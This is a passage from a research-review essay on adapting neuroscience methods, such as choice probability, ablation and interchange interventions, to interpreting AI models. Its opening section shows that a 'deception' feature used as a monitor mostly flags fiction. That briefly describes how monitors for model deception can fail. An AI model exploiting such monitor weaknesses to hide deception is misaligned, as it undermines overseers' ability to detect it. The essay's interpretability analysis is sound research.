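| Everything else | 98,900 | 989 | 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,949 | 640 |

At the low threshold, the feature is active in 60 percent of deceptive responses and 1.9 percent of the others. This gives a Bayes factor of about 32, which is strong evidence by the usual convention. But only one response in a thousand is deceptive, so 60 of the 1,949 responses with an active feature, or 3 percent, involve deception by the model. At the high threshold, the Bayes factor is 49 and the proportion is still 5 percent.

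Raising the threshold makes the label look much better. At the high threshold, 630 of the 640 responses are about deception in some sense, so a language model that read the strongest examples would be right to call the feature "deception". But the label is still a poor way to tell whether the model is being deceptive. A monitor used only when nobody had asked for fiction would do much better. With the 1,000 stories removed, 30 of the 40 responses above the high threshold would be deceptive.

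### Decomposing effects instead of activations

Another approach starts from each unit's effect on the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) take a step in this direction in *Circuits Updates* with the *Jacobian lens*. It reads concepts from a model's middle layers using gradients, which measure how later results would respond to small changes in the activations. Their improved version fits separate gradients to different clusters of activations and discards clusters that give poor readings. In early tests it more reliably found intermediate results that the model used in its reasoning.

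Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, apply the idea to whole groups of units. Alongside a unit's receptive field, they consider its *projective field*, which is its effect on later stages. Its *contribution* to the output on a given input depends on both. The simplest version multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit:

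contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

In the toy network, the output is 1 × A + 0 × B, so unit A's contribution is A and unit B's is always 0. This remains true when the inputs are correlated and unit B predicts the choice.

A gradient at a single point can misstate a unit's contribution. Suppose the output equals h up to a limit of 1 and then stops rising. When h is 3, a small change in h has no effect, so multiplying h by the gradient gives a contribution of 0, even though the output would be 0 without h. *Integrated gradients* fixes this by averaging the gradient as h goes from 0 to its actual value. Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the contribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The contributions of all the units in a layer then add up to the difference between the output and its value at the starting point.

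Melander and colleagues studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For 50,000 images, they calculated how much units contributed to the score of the category the network favoured. Fewer units contributed strongly than were strongly active, and some highly active units lowered the score. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions, so each of its features, which they call *modes*, is a group of units that tend to affect the output together.

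To test the modes, the researchers removed the 2 percent of units that mattered most in the two modes for "black widow". This greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise that spider but left other categories largely unaffected. Across categories, they could completely eliminate the network's ability to recognise a category by removing fewer units when they chose the units by contribution rather than by activation.

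The contribution modes also matched image categories better than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. This advantage is partly built into the method. Contributions are calculated from the score of the network's highest-scoring category, which is usually the correct one, so the gradient adds information about the category to them. The removal tests are stronger evidence because they change the network and measure the effect on its accuracy. Contributions also depend on which output the researcher chooses. The highest-scoring category is an obvious choice for an image classifier, but a language model's next word is often only a small part of the behaviour researchers want to explain.

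## Which neuroscience methods work on AI models?

A researcher can read and change any activation in an AI model, which nobody can do in a brain. But the methods neuroscientists developed for recordings mostly rely on noise, and a model has no noise of its own. These two differences largely determine which methods work on models. Hu and colleagues don't assess the methods one by one, so most of the conclusions here are inferences from how each method works and from experiments on models, and few people have tested them directly.

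Some neuroscience methods work on AI models without changes. Researchers can train a decoder on activations and test it on new data, just as they do with firing rates. Haufe and colleagues' correction for misleading decoder weights also applies, as does Bayes' theorem when someone infers deception from an active feature. But the checks that relate the BOLD signal to neural activity have no counterpart, because a model has no blood flow or voxels.

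### Choice probability in a model without noise

A language model computes a score for every possible next *token* (a word or word fragment), turns the scores into probabilities, and then picks a token, and only this last step is random. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that identical inputs produce identical internal computations and identical scores for the answers.

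Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent, and a researcher samples 1,000 answers to the same prompt. About 600 will be "yes" and 400 "no". If a unit's activation is 3.7 before one answer, it is 3.7 before every answer. Every comparison between a "yes" trial and a "no" trial is therefore a tie, and a tie counts as half, so the choice probability is exactly 0.5. This is true of every unit, whether or not the model uses it. If the researcher lowers the *temperature* (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) to 0, the model gives the same answer every time, and choice probability is undefined.

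It is as if a monkey's sensory neurons were perfectly reliable and the monkey then rolled a weighted die. (Commercial services are messier. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that they can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. That variation comes from how the servers do the arithmetic, and a researcher who can't control it can't learn much from it.)

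### Adding noise by hand

Suppose a layer has three units, P, Q and R, and the readout gives them weights of 2, 1 and 0, so the decision variable is d = 2P + Q. We pick a prompt that puts d exactly on the threshold between "yes" and "no", add independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to each unit, and run the model many times.

A unit's choice correlation is its covariance with d, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The variance of d is 2² + 1² = 5, so the choice correlations are 2/√5 = 0.89 for P, 1/√5 = 0.45 for Q and 0 for R. If the noise in R has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in P, R's covariance with d becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and its choice correlation rises to 1.6/√5 = 0.72. The table converts these correlations into choice probabilities.

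| Unit | Readout weight | Choice probability, independent noise | Choice probability, P and R share noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Q | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| R | 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

With shared noise, R looks more involved in the decision than Q does, even though the readout doesn't use R. The researcher chose the noise correlations here, whereas an experimenter studying a brain has to accept the ones already present in the animal.

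Adding independent noise turns choice probability into a kind of intervention. The researcher assigns the noise at random, as a doctor assigns treatments in a clinical trial, so neither feedback nor a common input can explain why the noise added to a unit correlates with the choice. But this method is slow, whereas software can compute the gradient of d with respect to the three units, (2, 1, 0), in a single pass. Added noise may still be useful in a strongly nonlinear model, where it gives something like the average gradient over a neighbourhood. That helps when the gradient at one point is misleading, for example because a unit has reached its ceiling.

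The shape of the noise is hard to choose. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compares noise with the same variance in every unit, noise with a different variance in each unit, and noise with a full set of correlations between units. The correlations come from how the activations shift when the network's inputs are modified. Correlated noise is probably closer to what the later layers normally receive, but it also brings back the false signal in R.

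If a model can recognise noise added to its activations, a noisy run may differ from a clean one partly because the model responds to the noise itself. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests for this recognition with two-choice questions about sentences whose activations it has perturbed. Keeping the noise small should reduce the model's response to it, but then the model's answer will change only on prompts very close to the threshold.

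### Paraphrases and sampled reasoning

A researcher can also vary the prompt while keeping the relevant content the same. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* does this with models that take images as well as text. It creates several versions of a stimulus at each difficulty level and treats the resulting variation in the model's decision signal as a stand-in for sensory noise.

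Varying the wording of a prompt seems reasonable for studying confidence. It is much less useful for finding out which units a model uses to decide, because the stimulus is no longer fixed. If some versions of a prompt say "purchase" and others say "buy", a unit might respond to the formal wording while that wording shifts the answer through a different part of the network. The unit would then correlate with the answer without influencing it. The same problem can arise when a monkey watches new random dots on each trial. Britten and colleagues checked for it by replaying exactly the same dots, but repeating the same prompt to a model would remove all the variation.

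Sampled reasoning comes closer to the original measure. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, sampling one token at a time. If you run the same prompt repeatedly, the chains diverge without any added noise, and so do the activations just before the final answer. However, the reasoning text is a common input that influences both the activations and the answer.

Experimenters can rarely record a common input in a brain. In a model, the common input is the text, so they have a complete record of it. But the text also determines every activation, so choice probability returns to 0.5, or chance, among runs with the same text. Recordings alone therefore cannot show that an activation matters beyond the text that produced it. To show that, experimenters have to change the activation while keeping the text the same.

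### When the answer is already in the text

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input for the next one. After the model has written "yes", its later activations can reflect that "yes", and a probe trained on them may predict the answer perfectly. This is equivalent to feeding the toy network's output back into unit B.

In monkeys, even recording from silenced cortex didn't settle whether a choice signal was feedback, but in a language model the position of the reading can settle it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect* that a mask in these models stops activations at one position in the text from influencing those at earlier positions. A reading at the last token of the question, before the model has picked anything, therefore can't contain feedback from the answer, while activations read after the answer can't have caused it.

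Readings taken between the prompt and the answer need more care. Suppose a model writes, "The bridge opened in 1932, so it is older than the tower. Answer: yes." A reading at "Answer:" comes before the stated answer but after the word "older", which already reveals it. To find where the text reveals the answer, a researcher could cut it off at various points, have the model write many different endings from each, and count how many reach the same answer. If 60 percent of the endings say "yes" when the text stops after "1932", and 99 percent when it stops after "older", then a reading taken after "older" may only reflect what the text already says. (These numbers are invented.) An earlier reading avoids this problem, though the prompt could still be causing the activation and the answer separately.

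### Looking at the weights

Neuroscientists infer readout weights from choice correlations because they can't see how strongly each neuron influences the decision. In an AI model, they could see this directly. McGrath and colleagues describe this as almost the reverse of most causal research: people know the model's exact causal structure, down to its individual parameters, and can read every variable at once. But none of the numbers between the input and the output has an obvious meaning.

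Inferring the readout from correlations is pointless when you have the weights. For a layer next to the output, the weights show what the readout uses. For a middle layer, gradients add up the effects through all the later layers, though only for one input at a time and for small changes.

Researchers can test correlational methods on a network whose readout they already know. *Percept formation from neural populations in sensory decision-making tasks* used a simulated network of spiking neurons, with a "true" readout that added up the activity of 40 randomly chosen neurons over 50 milliseconds. It then tested whether sensitivity and choice signals could recover those two numbers. *How to find decision makers in neural circuits?* also uses artificial networks. In a simple chain from input to output, it identifies the decision maker as the first unit whose activity correlates significantly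 with the response, since later units only pass the decision on. Language models would be a harder test for either method because their layers all write to a shared running total, so there is no single chain to follow.

### Screening probes before intervening

A researcher with probes for 50 variables at each of 40 layers has 2,000 directions to check, and intervening on all of them, with controls, takes a lot of work. Methods that compare behaviour and neural activity on single trials could help decide which directions to test first. If the model uses a variable, it should tend to answer wrongly on trials where its activity encodes the wrong value of that variable. The intersection information of Pica and colleagues and the joint count of correct trials both test for this pattern.

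Nobody seems to have used intersection information to screen probes. The closest attempt is probably the confidence study, which tests whether, among equally strong stimuli, answers are more often correct when the decision signal is stronger.

That last condition is important because difficulty is the main confound. Suppose a probe is right on 795 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the model on 750. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 596. The researcher counts 635. The surplus could be mistaken for evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, but it comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions. On the 500 easy questions, the probe was right 99 percent of the time and the model 95 percent. On the 500 hard ones, the figures were 60 and 55 percent. If errors are independent within each group, both should be right on about 470 easy questions and 165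 hard ones, which adds up to the 635 observed.

In animals, researchers solve this by repeating one stimulus. With a model, they could compare questions of similar difficulty or paraphrases of one question, though either would only reduce the problem.

The probe also has to make some mistakes, or the joint count will equal the model's accuracy. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the probe never errs but the model does. The joint count is uninformative there, but the information is just as clear when the model's answer is wrong, which suggests that the falsehood arises later. A poor score should therefore move a probe down the list but not rule it out. Screening would be more valuable where intervention isn't possible, for example with activations that a company has stored from past conversations.

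The distance-to-bound method needs a substitute for reaction time when applied to a model, because a model puts every token through the same number of layers however hard the question is. A natural choice is the gap between the scores of the model's top two answers. If the model's own boundary resembles the probe's, inputs whose activations lie far from the probe's boundary should tend to have large gaps. As with brain scans, anything that makes an input easy could produce this correlation, even if the two boundaries differ.

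### Self-repair after deletion

Interventions carry over best from neuroscience to AI models. A researcher can set any unit in a model to any value, though the result can still be misleading. Panzeri and colleagues could mostly only propose this kind of intervention for neurons.

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. In each layer, an *attention* part moves information between positions in the text and an *MLP* part processes each position separately. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes, known as *self-repair*, together restored about 70 percent of the score that the answer had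 lost.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. In several families of models, they found self-repair, meaning that the rest of the network compensated for the missing head. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. The amount varied a lot from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from a step that rescales the activations before the output. Removing a head usually makes the combined activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

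"Repair" may be the wrong word. For example, unit A might add 10 to an answer's score, and a later unit, C, might react to A. If C is a counterweight, it always subtracts 70 percent of what A adds. If C is a backup, it adds 7 only when A adds less than 2, and otherwise does nothing.

| Score with... | A intact | A at half strength | A deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C as counterweight | 10 − 7 = 3 | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 | 0 |
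| C as backup | 10 | 5 | 7 |

Deleting A lowers the score by 3 in both cases, even though A alone accounts for 10. Only the middle column shows whether C responds in proportion or switches on.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of graded test on four language models that were judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between the one for a true statement and the one for its false twin, and measured how later units responded. Of the 81 later units that the neurons could reach, 68 responded reliably and almost linearly. Fifty-two of these were counterweights, which pushed against the neurons' effect, and the other 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the settings in between fairly well. The researchers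 conclude that when a network seems to repair itself after an ablation, the counterweights are pushing back less and nothing new has switched on.

This is convincing for their task, but the task has a single answer token, and they picked units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. Other work still finds backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) argues that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Its method removes the main units, then looks for units whose deletion now matters. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, it recovered the backup heads that earlier researchers had described. Ahmad and colleagues tested heads in the same circuit, and all seven that followed their rule were counterweights. Both mechanisms may occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), as researchers removed ten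 heads one at a time from a small model, the backup contribution grew while the suppression faded to almost nothing.

Monkeys with a silenced LIP also recovered, but they took hundreds of trials to adapt. A model's self-repair happens within a single forward pass. Its weights don't change during testing, so each run starts from the same state and repeated testing won't weaken an effect.

Hu and colleagues describe a closer parallel from a mouse experiment. Both halves of a premotor area hold activity that predicts the mouse's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. For the same reason, it makes sense to delete model components together when they are suspected of compensating for each other.

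Silencing can also exaggerate a part's importance. Hu and colleagues give the example of the zebra finch, which stops singing properly as soon as a certain song region is silenced but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing disturbs the circuits downstream, so the immediate effect overstates what the region itself does.

### Activations the model never produces

Deletion can disturb a model in a similar way, by giving later layers values unlike any they have received before. An interchange intervention can also do this, even though it copies only values from real runs. For example, suppose a pair of activations always stays within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which no input produces because it is 1.41 from the origin.

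In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such shifts with three common methods, including interchange along directions trained for the purpose and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. To show how these shifts can mislead, they also built a small network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Real A inputs activate either unit 1 or unit 2, and no real input activates unit 3. To turn a B into an A, they added the average difference between the two classes' activations. The network then answered "A", but for one of the two kinds of B input it did so entirely through unit 3. Someone who checked only the output would wrongly think the intervention had worked through the units the network normally uses to recognize an A.

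An unnatural activation is harmless if it differs only in ways that later computation ignores. Whether it matters also depends on the claim. Unit 3 is enough if you only want to control the output. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training their interventions to stay close to natural activations with the same content. In a small artificial task, directions that caused less of a shift also worked better on new classes. They warn that this approach lowers the risk of activating a hidden route but does not eliminate it.

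This problem is worse in animal experiments. Stimulating neurons with an electric current or a flash of light makes neighbouring ones fire together in a way they rarely do on their own, and the experimenter usually can't tell how unnatural the resulting pattern is. In a model, you can measure how far the pattern is from the nearest real activations and count the units that have never been active before.

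### A direction that works for the wrong reason

The best-known dispute about interventions concerns interchange along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, start with a tiny network that copies its input, x, to its output. The hidden units are (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ carries x but is disconnected from the output, like unit B. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, since it is 0 for every input.

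Suppose we run the network on x = 1, but set its activity along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ to the value it has when x = 5. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁ and do not differ in h₂. The interchange splits that difference evenly, adding 2 to each unit, so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction carried x to the output. In fact, the edit used information from h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which is normally inactive.

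Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. In one unfinished sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John then gives some milk to someone, and the model has to name that person. The right answer is "Mary". The researchers trained directions inside one MLP layer and in the residual stream just after it to carry the order of the two names, so that an interchange would make the model prefer "John". The first three rows show how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A value above 100 percent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

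| What they copied | Inside the MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |
| Answers that the trained direction flipped | 4.2% | 74.8% |

In the residual stream, the three versions give similar results. In the MLP layer, the direction works only when its disconnected part is included, and copying the whole layer does slightly worse than changing nothing. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

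Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion and show that the test for illusions can reject a good direction. Everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal in the tiny network. But lowering h₂ by 1 and raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so the test counts part of the h₃ direction as disconnected. Without that part, the interchange from x = 5 moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test classes h₃ as an illusion too.

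They also treat flipping 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that the other measure can reach 50 percent when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2 usually starts by favouring the right name by about 33 to 1. Closing 46.7 percent of an average gap would reduce this to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real loss of confidence.

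Wu and colleagues seem to be right about the test that removes the disconnected part, but their objection doesn't apply to the result for the whole layer, which is better evidence. If we treat h₁ and h₂ as one layer and h₃ as a path around it, copying the whole layer from x = 5 gives (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, so the layer wasn't carrying the signal. This check uses only values that the layer really produces. Both teams also found that the residual stream carries the order of the names and the MLP layer barely does.

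Gauld and colleagues' experiment on mice is the nearest animal counterpart. Most of the effect of stimulating the mice's cortex came from neurons that, much like h₂, carried no information about the touch or the response in normal trials. An experimenter who aimed at informative neurons and also activated dormant ones nearby could easily attribute the effect to the wrong cells. Nobody can check this by copying the complete state of a brain area from one trial to another.

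### Hu and colleagues' principles

Hu and colleagues start from the rule that every finding depends on how it was measured, and they propose five principles for moving from observations to mechanisms. The first is to treat the choice of level (a neuron, a feature, a circuit, a population) as a hypothesis. The second is to separate information that is represented from information that later computation uses. The third is to separate the fact that a part matters from what it does, and the fourth is to work out how the parts depend on one another. The fifth is to look for what stays the same across conditions and models, and to go back to the beginning if it isn't what the researchers expected.

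The distinction between whether a part matters and what role it has is the most useful of these for AI models. In both self-repair and dormant pathways, an intervention clearly has an effect or clearly has none, but the obvious account of the part's role is wrong. The principle about levels also matters in practice. Hu and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts found different features that occupied much the same subspaces. If that is typical, a claim about one labelled feature is less secure than a claim about the group it belongs to.

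However, Hu and colleagues' advice on how to show that a network uses information is too weak. They write that researchers most commonly remove or change the information and check whether later computation changes as expected, but Makelov and colleagues' direction between h₁ and h₂ passes that check perfectly. A careful reader who followed Hu and colleagues' starting rule would worry about the measurement, but the rule doesn't include copying the whole layer.

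The principles are questions to ask in order, but they don't include a standard for when an answer is good enough or an example of a study that would have reached a different conclusion by following them. They also don't address the differences in noise and access between brains and models. Neuroscientists usually start with recordings because interventions are hard, but researchers working with an open model often have no reason to delay interventions.

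The verdicts in this table assume that the researcher has the model's weights and can change its activations.

| Method | What it needs | Verdict for AI models | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding with a probe | Labelled inputs | Works unchanged, with the same limits | Information the model never uses |
| Reverse inference from a feature | Base rates for the setting | Works unchanged | Other things that activate the feature |
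| Choice probability, identical prompts | Activations that vary | Pointless: exactly 0.5 before any sampling | None, as nothing varies |
| Choice probability, added noise | A prompt near the threshold | Works, but gradients are usually quicker | Correlated noise, or a reaction to the noise |
| Choice probability, paraphrases | Many versions of one prompt | Weak evidence | Wording that affects both unit and answer |
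| Choice probability, sampled reasoning | Many runs of one prompt | Weak evidence | The text written so far |
| Inferring the readout from correlations | The full noise covariance | Pointless, except to test the method | Shared noise |
| Timing of choice signals | The position and layer of each reading | Works better than in brains | Text that gives the answer away early |
| Intersection information, or correct against incorrect answers | A model and a probe that both make errors | Promising for screening, but largely untried | Difficulty of the question |
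| Distance to the boundary | A gap between answer scores, in place of reaction time | Needs adapting | Anything that makes an input easy |
| Silencing, as deletion | A comparison with random deletions | Works well, but a null result is weak | Self-repair and unnatural activations |
| Writing in a pattern, as interchange | Matched inputs and a whole-layer check | The best evidence of use | Dormant pathways |
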